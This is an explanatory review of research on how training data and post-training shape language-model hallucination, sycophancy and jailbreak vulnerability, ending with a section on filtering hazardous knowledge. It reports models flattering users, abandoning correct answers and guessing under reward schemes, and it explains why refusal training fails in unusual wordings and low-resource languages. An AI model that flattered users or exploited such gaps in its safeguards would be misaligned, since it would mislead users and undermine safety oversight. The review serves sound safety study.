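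In another experiment, researchers taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, using 1,000 statements for each fact. On direct questions, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. A program was then used to identify the capital from each model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. It picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. The program's overall accuracy fell by more than that. With Gemma 2 9B, it dropped from 88.1 to 61.7 percent, and more than half of the extra errors named a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. Direct questions can therefore overstate how often a learned falsehood affects a decision and miss other errors caused by the false training.

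False claims on the web usually appear alongside true ones that contradict them, and some errors may be harder to learn than others. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a model gave to it and to all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. A model that merely matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution a 50 percent share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59 percent, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, the correct solution got only 44 to 49 percent at every size tested. The wrong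 solutions were slightly shorter, which explains most of the shortfall from 50 percent.

In a related test on models with up to 3 billion parameters, making the choice of wrong answer predictable lowered the correct share from 55% to 43%. A different false rule was an exception and did lose probability to the correct answer. These models were small and trained mostly on mathematics, so applying the main result to ordinary text is a large extrapolation. If it does carry over, training may partly filter out scattered mistakes but not a misconception that people keep repeating in the same form.

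A model could also learn what sounds true instead of what is true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first see obvious truths and falsehoods, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The models must then judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance rose and fell during pretraining, so more pretraining does not reliably fix the problem.

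### Common associations that override the prompt

Even true text can lead to false answers if some associations are much more common than others. Suppose someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute this to the many training passages that link short distances with walking. They describe a competition between a common "shortcut" association and the one that the prompt requires:

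P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) × (c_s / c_c)

Here π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the shortcut and correct associations in the training data, and c_s and c_c are the probabilities that each association gives to its own answer. Hu and colleagues assume that c_s is at least as large as c_c, so if the shortcut association is 20 times as common as the correct one, its answer is at least about 20 times as likely.

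This result relies on the strong assumption that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations. That largely presupposes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether models use the prompt properly. A more general version lets the prompt shift the odds by a limited factor. With a 20-to-1 imbalance, a prompt that favours the correct association by a factor of 5 would still leave the shortcut ahead by 4 to 1, while a factor of 50 would put the correct association ahead.

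To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, except for one decisive fact that matched only one of them. Models had to choose between the two names without a search tool. Error rates ranged from 2.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had helped write the questions, to 37.2 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. The models also answered two separate questions about the decisive fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting had answered both correctly in 61 percent of its errors. No model, at any setting, got both wrong in more than 5.5 percent of its errors, so complete ignorance of the decisive fact explains few of them.

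The experiment does not show that frequency was the cause. Hu and colleagues did not measure how often the associations appeared in the training data. They used the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page as a proxy for fame. By that measure, the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of the questions, but every model setting had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. They suggest that the errors depend on the link between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. A simpler explanation is that the errors may be recall failures of the kind that Calderon and colleagues found, since adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt reduced errors to zero in six of the eight model settings and to at most 3.4 percent in the other two.

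Recall is a less likely explanation for their second test, which used 500 everyday choices similar to the car-wash question. The prompt stated the decisive constraint, yet error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. These errors are better evidence that a familiar association can override the prompt. Confirming that frequency makes the association strong would require training models on data that varies how often the association appears.

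### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People or other models write the answers used in fine-tuning, and these answers can contain facts that the base model never learned. A common conjecture was that imitating them teaches a model to make unfounded claims. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training on such facts affects what a model already knows. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question in their dataset with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

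The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on a development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the unknown examples had become harmful. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts still answered 95.6 percent of the questions that the base model had reliably answered when training stopped early, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes. A model fine-tuned only on well-known facts scored 98.4 percent after the same number of passes. A simple equation fitted the results across all the mixed datasets:

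test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / dataset size)

Learning an unknown example therefore cost about as much accuracy as learning a known one gained.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They tested the smaller Qwen model on facts it already knew that were left out of the fine-tuning data. Its accuracy peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned new facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent.

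They also tested two possible explanations for this. Fine-tuning might teach a model a general habit of answering without knowledge, or new facts might interfere with similar facts the model already stores. They taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others with random codes as names. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. This suggests interference, because the facts were equally new in both cases and a general habit of guessing should have done similar damage. In the original setting, a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

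This is strong evidence that interference causes the loss of old knowledge. But Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model previously got right. Their test therefore leaves out questions that the model could never answer, which is where a habit of guessing would mainly show.

Later work by other groups supports the basic finding. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested models on invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a birth year. When every fine-tuning example for one attribute was new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model already knew. Mixing in known examples of the same attribute reduced the damage, so the overall share of new facts mattered less than whether one type of fact was entirely new.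 The models also paid less attention to the person's name as their errors increased. Adding a few known facts late in training restored this attention and removed many of the errors.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, used real assistant conversations instead of short questions. They broke the training answers into separate claims, checked which ones the base model Qwen 3 4B could consistently recall, and varied the share of these known claims in the training data. The resulting models wrote biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 51.8 percent of the claims in the biographies when all the training claims were known, 39.5 percent when half were known, and 39.1 percent when none were. Nearly all of the drop therefore occurred between all and half, although the number of claims per training answer also varied. The model trained only on known claims made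 fewer supported claims in total, partly because it abstained more often.

### Why a gap does not explain an answer

A gap in the data explains why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. Jung and Gonen tested models on invented concepts, which none could have learned about, and hallucination rates ranged from 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 percent for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's rate was low partly because it abstained relatively often in general, including on real concepts. Model size does not explain the differences. When asked for the location of invented events and other entities, Qwen 3 hallucinated 16.1 percent of the time with 14 billion parameters and 43.1 percent with 32 billion. Extra training on specialist text had mixed effects on hallucination about invented medical terms. MedGemma 4B hallucinated less than the general model Gemma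 3 4B (47.2 percent against 90.1 percent), but BioMistral 7B hallucinated more than Mistral 7B (76.0 percent against 66.8 percent).

Fine-tuning data can influence whether a model answers or abstains. Becker and colleagues put 302 abstentions in each of their three training sets, but the model trained only on known claims abstained for 214 of the 500 people, compared with 13 for the model trained on the half-known set and 4 for the model trained on the set with no known claims. A plausible reason is that only the first model's training data was consistent, with answers that stated what the model could recall and abstentions where that was not enough. The other two models also learned to state claims that they could not recall.

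## Does later training teach models to guess?

Post-training could teach a base model to abstain when it lacks an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most developers instead reward guessing, because they grade models like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 10 percent chance of being right, giving it has an expected score of 0.1 points, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues state the general result that if every response scores one or zero and abstentions score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds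 nothing conclusive.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks. Nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates chat answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use language models as graders, which may mark some wrong guesses as correct.

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers want their models to rank well on them. The automatic rewards in reinforcement learning can encourage guessing more directly. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention gets 0. If a model abstains in half of its attempts at a hard question and guesses in the other half, and one guess in ten is right, the average reward is 0.05. A common form of reinforcement learning makes attempts that score above the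 average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Guesses get 0.1 on average and abstentions get 0, so training makes the model guess more and abstain less, even though nine guesses in ten are wrong.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

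c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by the positive number 1 − t gives c(1 − t) − (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c − t. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when c is greater than t. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points respectively (the paper misprints the 3 as 2). A model that is 80 percent sure would, on average, gain 0.2 points by answering at the 0.75 threshold but lose 1 point at the 0.9 threshold.

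For a fuller example, take a calibrated model and 100 questions. The model is 95 percent sure of its answers to 50 of them, 80 percent sure on 20, and 30 percent sure on the remaining 30. The table gives the expected results of three policies.

| Confidence of the answers it gives | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 80 and 30 percent | 72.5 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 45 | −10 | −175 |
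| 95 and 80 percent | 63.5 | 6.5 | 63.5 | 57 | 44 | 5 |
| 95 percent only | 47.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 45 | 40 | 25 |

Without a penalty, the model does best by answering everything, although it then gives 21 more false answers than if it withheld its weakest guesses. With a penalty of 1 or 3, it does best by withholding those guesses, and with a penalty of 9, it does best by giving only its surest answers.

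Abstaining also withholds some correct answers. Withholding the 30 weakest answers gives up 9 correct ones to avoid 21 wrong ones, which many users would accept. Withholding the next 20 gives up 16 correct answers to avoid only 4 wrong ones. A model can reduce this loss only by getting better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. Becker and colleagues' most accurate model similarly made fewer supported claims in total, but they changed the example answers and not the reward, so their experiment does not test the grading argument.

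Kalai and colleagues want graders to state the threshold because the best policy for when to answer depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may rank high under one penalty and low under another for reasons unrelated to its abilities. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every level by adjusting when it answers, and researchers can check whether it does so by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds. They also want the penalties added to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

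### Confidence before and after post-training

The grading argument shows which behavior maximizes a model's accuracy score. It is weaker evidence about what post-training has done to real models, and the 2025 paper contains no experiment that trains a model under different grading rules. The paper's main evidence that post-training harms calibration is OpenAI's pair of charts for GPT-4.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models, from base models to released assistants, and recorded the probability of each option. They measured the lead of each model's first choice over its second as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. For example, a lead of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead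 five times as large means odds of about 148 to 1.

Accuracy changed far less, by a few percentage points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA. The released assistants gave their chosen option a median probability of between 0.89 and 1.0, well above the share of questions they got right. Yao and colleagues say they measured firmness, not calibration, but such a gap suggests overconfidence.

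The timing does not fit a simple version of the grading argument. In Tülu 3, the lead grew during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then stayed the same through the final stage, the one with automatic right-or-wrong rewards. Something else must have made that model more confident, perhaps the assured tone of the example answers. In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the lead grew at every stage. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the questions offered no option to abstain, so the results may not carry over to larger models that can say "I don't know".

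Post-training also removes some false statements. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO make models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A model can therefore become more accurate in post-training while its confidence becomes less useful for spotting the remaining errors.

### Separating knowledge from guessing

A model can give few wrong answers because it knows a lot or because it abstains when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, designed a benchmark to measure the two separately. Its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It made the same complaint about accuracy scores as Kalai and colleagues: they give models, and the laboratories training them, a reason to attempt every question. All but three of the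 models tested at the time gave more wrong answers than right ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy. It reports accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate:

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the remaining questions.

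Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67, so it answered 79 − 67 = 12 percent of the questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21 percent correctly, including those errors, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51 to 63 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate on the benchmark, 4 percent.

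The published scores imply that Carbon also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The three highest net scores are 67, 65 and 64, all for versions of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's can be at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, this limits its accuracy to about 66 percent. But Carbon answers at most about 4 percent of all questions wrongly, compared with 12 percent for Fable.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. If Carbon answers 60 percent of questions correctly, it answers 1.6 percent incorrectly. With a penalty of three points, Carbon would then score about 55 and Fable 43, unless Fable responded to the higher penalty by withholding more answers.

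Fable could be well calibrated despite its hallucination rate of 57 percent. Its right and wrong answers together covered about 91 percent of the questions, and 87 percent of those answers were right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model faced 100 questions, was 87 percent sure of each of 91 answers, and abstained on the other nine questions. It would have the same hallucination rate, and under a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it should give all 91 answers. A model that knows little can have a low rate if it abstains on nearly every question it would get wrong. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has a rate of 8 percent.

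The comparison shows that current models can abstain instead of inventing an answer when they don't know one, and that models that know more don't always do this better. It can't show why Carbon abstains more than Fable, because the two differ in training data and design as well as post-training. To isolate the effect of grading, researchers would have to post-train the same base model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and then compare how often each version answers correctly and how often it answers wrongly.

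### How approval can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. When a user believes something false, a model that agrees produces a hallucination, even if it would have given the right answer to a neutral question.

Training on human preferences can teach a model to accept false premises. Suppose a question contains a false premise, and people comparing two answers choose the one that accepts it 60 percent of the time, perhaps because they believe it themselves. A reward model that fits these choices scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the RLHF objective, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training to the optimum multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a model that first accepted the premise in 20 percent of its answers would accept it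 in about 94 percent. With β = 1, it would accept the premise in only about 27 percent. If the penalty is weak, a slight preference among raters can therefore make the model agree almost every time.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because users complained that the chatbot praised any idea, even a plainly harmful one. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate approval ratings, according to the Russian journalist Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

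However, preference training is probably not the main source of sycophancy in most open models. Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. In one test, they challenged a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. Preference training lowered this rate by 5 to 6 percentage points in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by about 3 points in Olmo 3. The finished models still switched in 43 to 68 percent of cases.

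Two other tests covered agreement with users' opinions and the habit of validating users instead of challenging them. Across all three tests and all three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on the validation test much more, by 27 to 35 points from the base model, although the researchers could score only the base models' coherent answers. In Olmo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by about 2 points during preference training and by about 12 in a later stage. Human approval cannot directly explain the second increase, because that stage used automatic rewards.

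Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because they measured two different behaviours. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested already showed it and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so part of the effect was not deference.

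The other behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. After a correct answer, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Three of the base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base model did when equally confident. The fourth base model stopped giving usable answers after the objection. When the reply named a wrong option instead, the post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same claim came before the question, it changed only 12 to 52 percent of their answers. High initial confidence barely reduced how often several models gave in to the objection.

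*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* complicates the claim that post-training creates this second behaviour. Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as though the model had given it, then had the user disagree. Most of the models already yielded before post-training, which then raised or lowered how much they yielded on average. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, disagreement initially raised the probability of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 steps of midtraining, this difference had grown to 59 points.

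This jump occurred when developers added instruction-style data to the training mix. In another model, Apertus 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Both cases suggest that models learn to yield partly by imitating assistant-style text, at whatever stage of training they first see it. But both studies compared saved versions of a model rather than running controlled experiments, so the data may not be the cause. The studies also used different tests, and a model may defend its own correct answer to a factual question differently from a moral verdict that someone else wrote for it.

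Approval ratings could still be the cause of GPT-4o's flattery. The open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, which may reward different behavior than the reactions of people using a product do.

Sycophancy leads to false statements at widely varying rates. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a test in which users kept repeating the same false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, 0.08 to 12.3 percent of replies affirmed the statement, and some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it. These rates are much lower than those for the small open models, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

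### Which weaknesses have faded

Older measurements may no longer describe current models. News reports in November 2026, including Губайловский's, described a Stanford study, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which found that models had almost stopped inventing references but flattered users more. Queen and Zou repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across model release dates. They called a finding expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect by September 2026.

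By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted, and three had grown stronger. An expired finding may still hold for some individual models, because the classification depends on the trend.

The finding that models often invent references is among those that no longer hold. In a 2023 study, 55 percent of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented any. Turner (2026), in a commentary also titled *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the rate for the leading models at or near zero. This fits Kalai and Vempala's view that invented references are not statistically inevitable. Models still hallucinate about niche subjects and invent names of software packages, but less than they used to.

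Invented references still reach the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. This is consistent with the retest, because authors writing in 2025 used older models, and a small failure rate across millions of papers would still produce many fake references.

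Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception have expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when challenged. The small open models in the studies of training stages may therefore respond to objections differently from today's leading assistants. But models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preference is one of the three effects that have grown stronger. One possible reason for the difference is that a program can check whether a model kept a correct answer, while the reward for praise still depends on someone's judgment. Queen and Zou could not test this explanation because they compared finished models from eight developers.

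## Which limits of the training data leave models open to jailbreaks?

A model complies with a harmful request when its refusal training fails to apply and it can produce the answer. Both conditions depend partly on the training data. The refusal examples in post-training cover only a small part of what a model can read and write, while pretraining text can teach it the harmful answers.

### Two ways that safety training can fail

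*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a user can word a request so that refusing it conflicts with the first two goals. The model then sometimes continues the text or follows the instructions instead of refusing. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

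Wei and colleagues tested these two explanations on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were current in spring 2023. They took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one of the 32 and Claude to none. The researchers then designed attacks based on the two explanations, added some already circulating online, and judged the answers by hand. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model. At least one of the three strongest attacks succeeded on 96 percent of a further 317 requests against GPT-4 and 99 percent against Claude.

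In these totals, the attacker gets several tries at each request, and most of the attacks worked on fewer than half of the requests when used alone. Two comparisons provide better evidence for competing objectives. The researchers changed only the part of an attack meant to create the conflict, and GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22 to 6 percent in one comparison and from 25 percent to zero in the other.

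Mismatched generalisation implies that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks. When requests were written in one unusual text format, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of them and GPT-3.5 Turbo to only 3 percent, mostly because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand the format. But some simpler attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so GPT-4 was not more vulnerable overall. Claude resisted a family of popular attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but remained vulnerable to others.

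Wei and colleagues could not see the training data of any of these models, so they could not check whether the safety examples lacked the formats that worked as jailbreaks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new support for mismatched generalisation. The success rates from 2023 cannot be used to judge current models, but the explanations do not depend on them.

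### Refusal in other languages

Comparing languages is a cleaner test of mismatched generalisation, because researchers can keep the request the same and change only the language. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, traces this research to Yong and colleagues and Deng and colleagues, who both found that safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages, meaning those with little available training text. The gap persisted in *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of matched harmful requests, where refusal rates fell from about 90 percent in English to between 35 and 55 percent in four West African languages.

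A model that does not refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language may have misunderstood it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) therefore also measured responses to harmless requests. Models still answered these in low-resource languages, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the missing refusals.

The same project tested whether the models' internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in 23 languages. In most of them, a score computed from this activity ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some models separated the two kinds of request well even in languages in which they seldom refused. The signal was weaker in low-resource languages but still present. Plausibly, pretraining taught the models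 to recognise harm in many languages, while safety training connected that recognition to refusal in only some of them.

The gap between safeguards in English and in other languages depends on the languages and models tested. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human annotators, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the safeguards it examined.

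Adding safety examples in more languages helps, at least partly. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on automatically generated safety examples in several languages and reported a substantial fall in unsafe answers. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) lists several newer training methods with the same aim, but notes that the usual tests record only whether a model refuses. These tests therefore miss answers that go along with a user's dangerous assumption, and they can also count poor grammar as poor safety. It remains uncertain whether broader training data can close the gap completely.

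Unusual wording poses a similar problem, but there are far more possible wordings than languages. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure to respond consistently when the wording changes but the intent does not. The researchers trained a model to refuse 100 harmful requests and a jailbreak version of each, then tested it on 100 other requests in the same format. Success on such a test would show that refusal extends to new requests, but not necessarily to new kinds of wording. Wei and colleagues argued that safety training must become as broad as the model's abilities, which grow with every generation. There are also few safety examples for long conversations.

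### Why later training leaves harmful answers within reach

More refusal examples would matter less if a model had no harmful answers to give. *Mission Impossible* (2024) presents a statistical framework for analyzing such answers. It divides a request into a concept (its subject) and a query (the way the user asks about it). In this framework, each concept has a fixed set of possible answers, some of them harmful. Changing the query alters the probabilities of these answers but does not add or remove any.

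According to the framework's first theorem, a model that fits a large enough sample of text will learn to give harmful answers to certain requests if such answers follow those requests in the source of the text. The same property of pretraining makes a model repeat common misconceptions.

The second theorem concerns a model after safety training. It represents the model's probabilities for the possible answers as a point in a space. The space has a harmful region, where harmful answers are likely enough to count as a jailbreak. An attacker can move the point a limited distance by rewording the query. The theorem gives a minimum probability that some rewording will move the point into the harmful region. This minimum rises if the attacker can move the point further or if a larger share of the possible answers is harmful.

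This result requires the strong assumptions that the model always gives a meaningful answer about the concept and that suitable wordings exist for any movement within the allowed distance. Such wordings may not exist in real language, so the theorem does not predict a success rate for any actual model. Nor does it establish how hard a successful wording would be to find.

The RLHF objective provides a simpler reason why later training tends to suppress harmful answers instead of deleting them. As with sycophancy, training to the optimum only multiplies the odds of an answer. If the reward model scores a refusal higher than a harmful answer by an amount Δ, and β is again the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then

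odds of harmful answer after training = odds before training × e^(−Δ/β)

An answer that was possible before training therefore remains possible. For example, if the starting model gives a harmful answer half the time, and Δ is 1 and β is 0.2, training reduces the rate to about 0.7 percent. Someone who samples 100 answers would still have a 49 percent chance of getting at least one that is harmful. If unusual wording makes the reward model worse at detecting the harm, so that Δ is only 0.2, the rate after training is 27 percent.

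Both failure modes fit this calculation. The penalty competes with the reward for refusing, and that reward may be weak for requests unlike those in the safety data. Wei and colleagues made a related point about InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant whose training objective included this penalty and also rewarded continued accuracy on pretraining text. They concluded that more data and larger models would not remove the conflict. *Mission Impossible* proposes changing the penalty for harmful requests so that it keeps the model close to how the starting model would answer a harmless version of the same request.

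### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the corpus

Another approach is to remove harmful material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with relatively harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, or 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which kept about half of them.

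The filtered models did much worse on the hazardous questions and scored at chance level on the version of the test that did not display the answer options. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas a few hundred steps can usually undo safeguards added in post-training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid a leading post-training safeguard, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

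However, models trained on filtered data could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers included it in the prompt. In a deployed product, a search tool could supply such a passage. Combining filtering with the post-training safeguard made the models less likely to use these passages, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

These models had not been trained as assistants, so the experiment did not measure how often a model trained to refuse a request would still comply. A jailbreak might still get an assistant built on a filtered model to comply, but the assistant's answer would probably be wrong or useless. An attack success rate that counts any attempt to comply as a success would not capture this benefit of filtering.

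In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual medical tokens preserved more of the surrounding biology than deleting whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

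Rathi and Radford also tested a common objection to filtering, that a model may need to know about a subject to refuse requests about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions, and refusal generalised better in the models with token filtering than in the unfiltered one. Perhaps the unfamiliar subject was easy to distinguish from everything else, but the result does not establish the reason.

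### When exposure to harmful text helps

Other experiments found the opposite effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25 percent of the corpus. As expected, adding it made the base models more toxic. On one set of prompts, the average toxicity score was 41.4 out of 100 with clean data and 49.5 with 10 percent 4chan text.

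After the researchers tried to reduce toxicity, the model trained with 10 percent forum text became less toxic than the clean model, reversing their earlier order. One method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text. Weak steering lowered the forum-trained model's toxicity score to 16.3. Strong steering lowered the clean model's score to 19.8 and did more damage to its ability to predict ordinary text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also worked better on the forum-trained model, leaving a score of 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better on the forum-trained model. Above about 10 percent, adding more forum text made steering less effective.

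The proposed explanation is that a network with limited space stores a rare concept in patterns it also uses for other things, and that more examples give the concept a more distinct pattern, which later training can suppress with fewer side effects. In support of this, simple classifiers identified toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with forum text than from that of the model trained without it.

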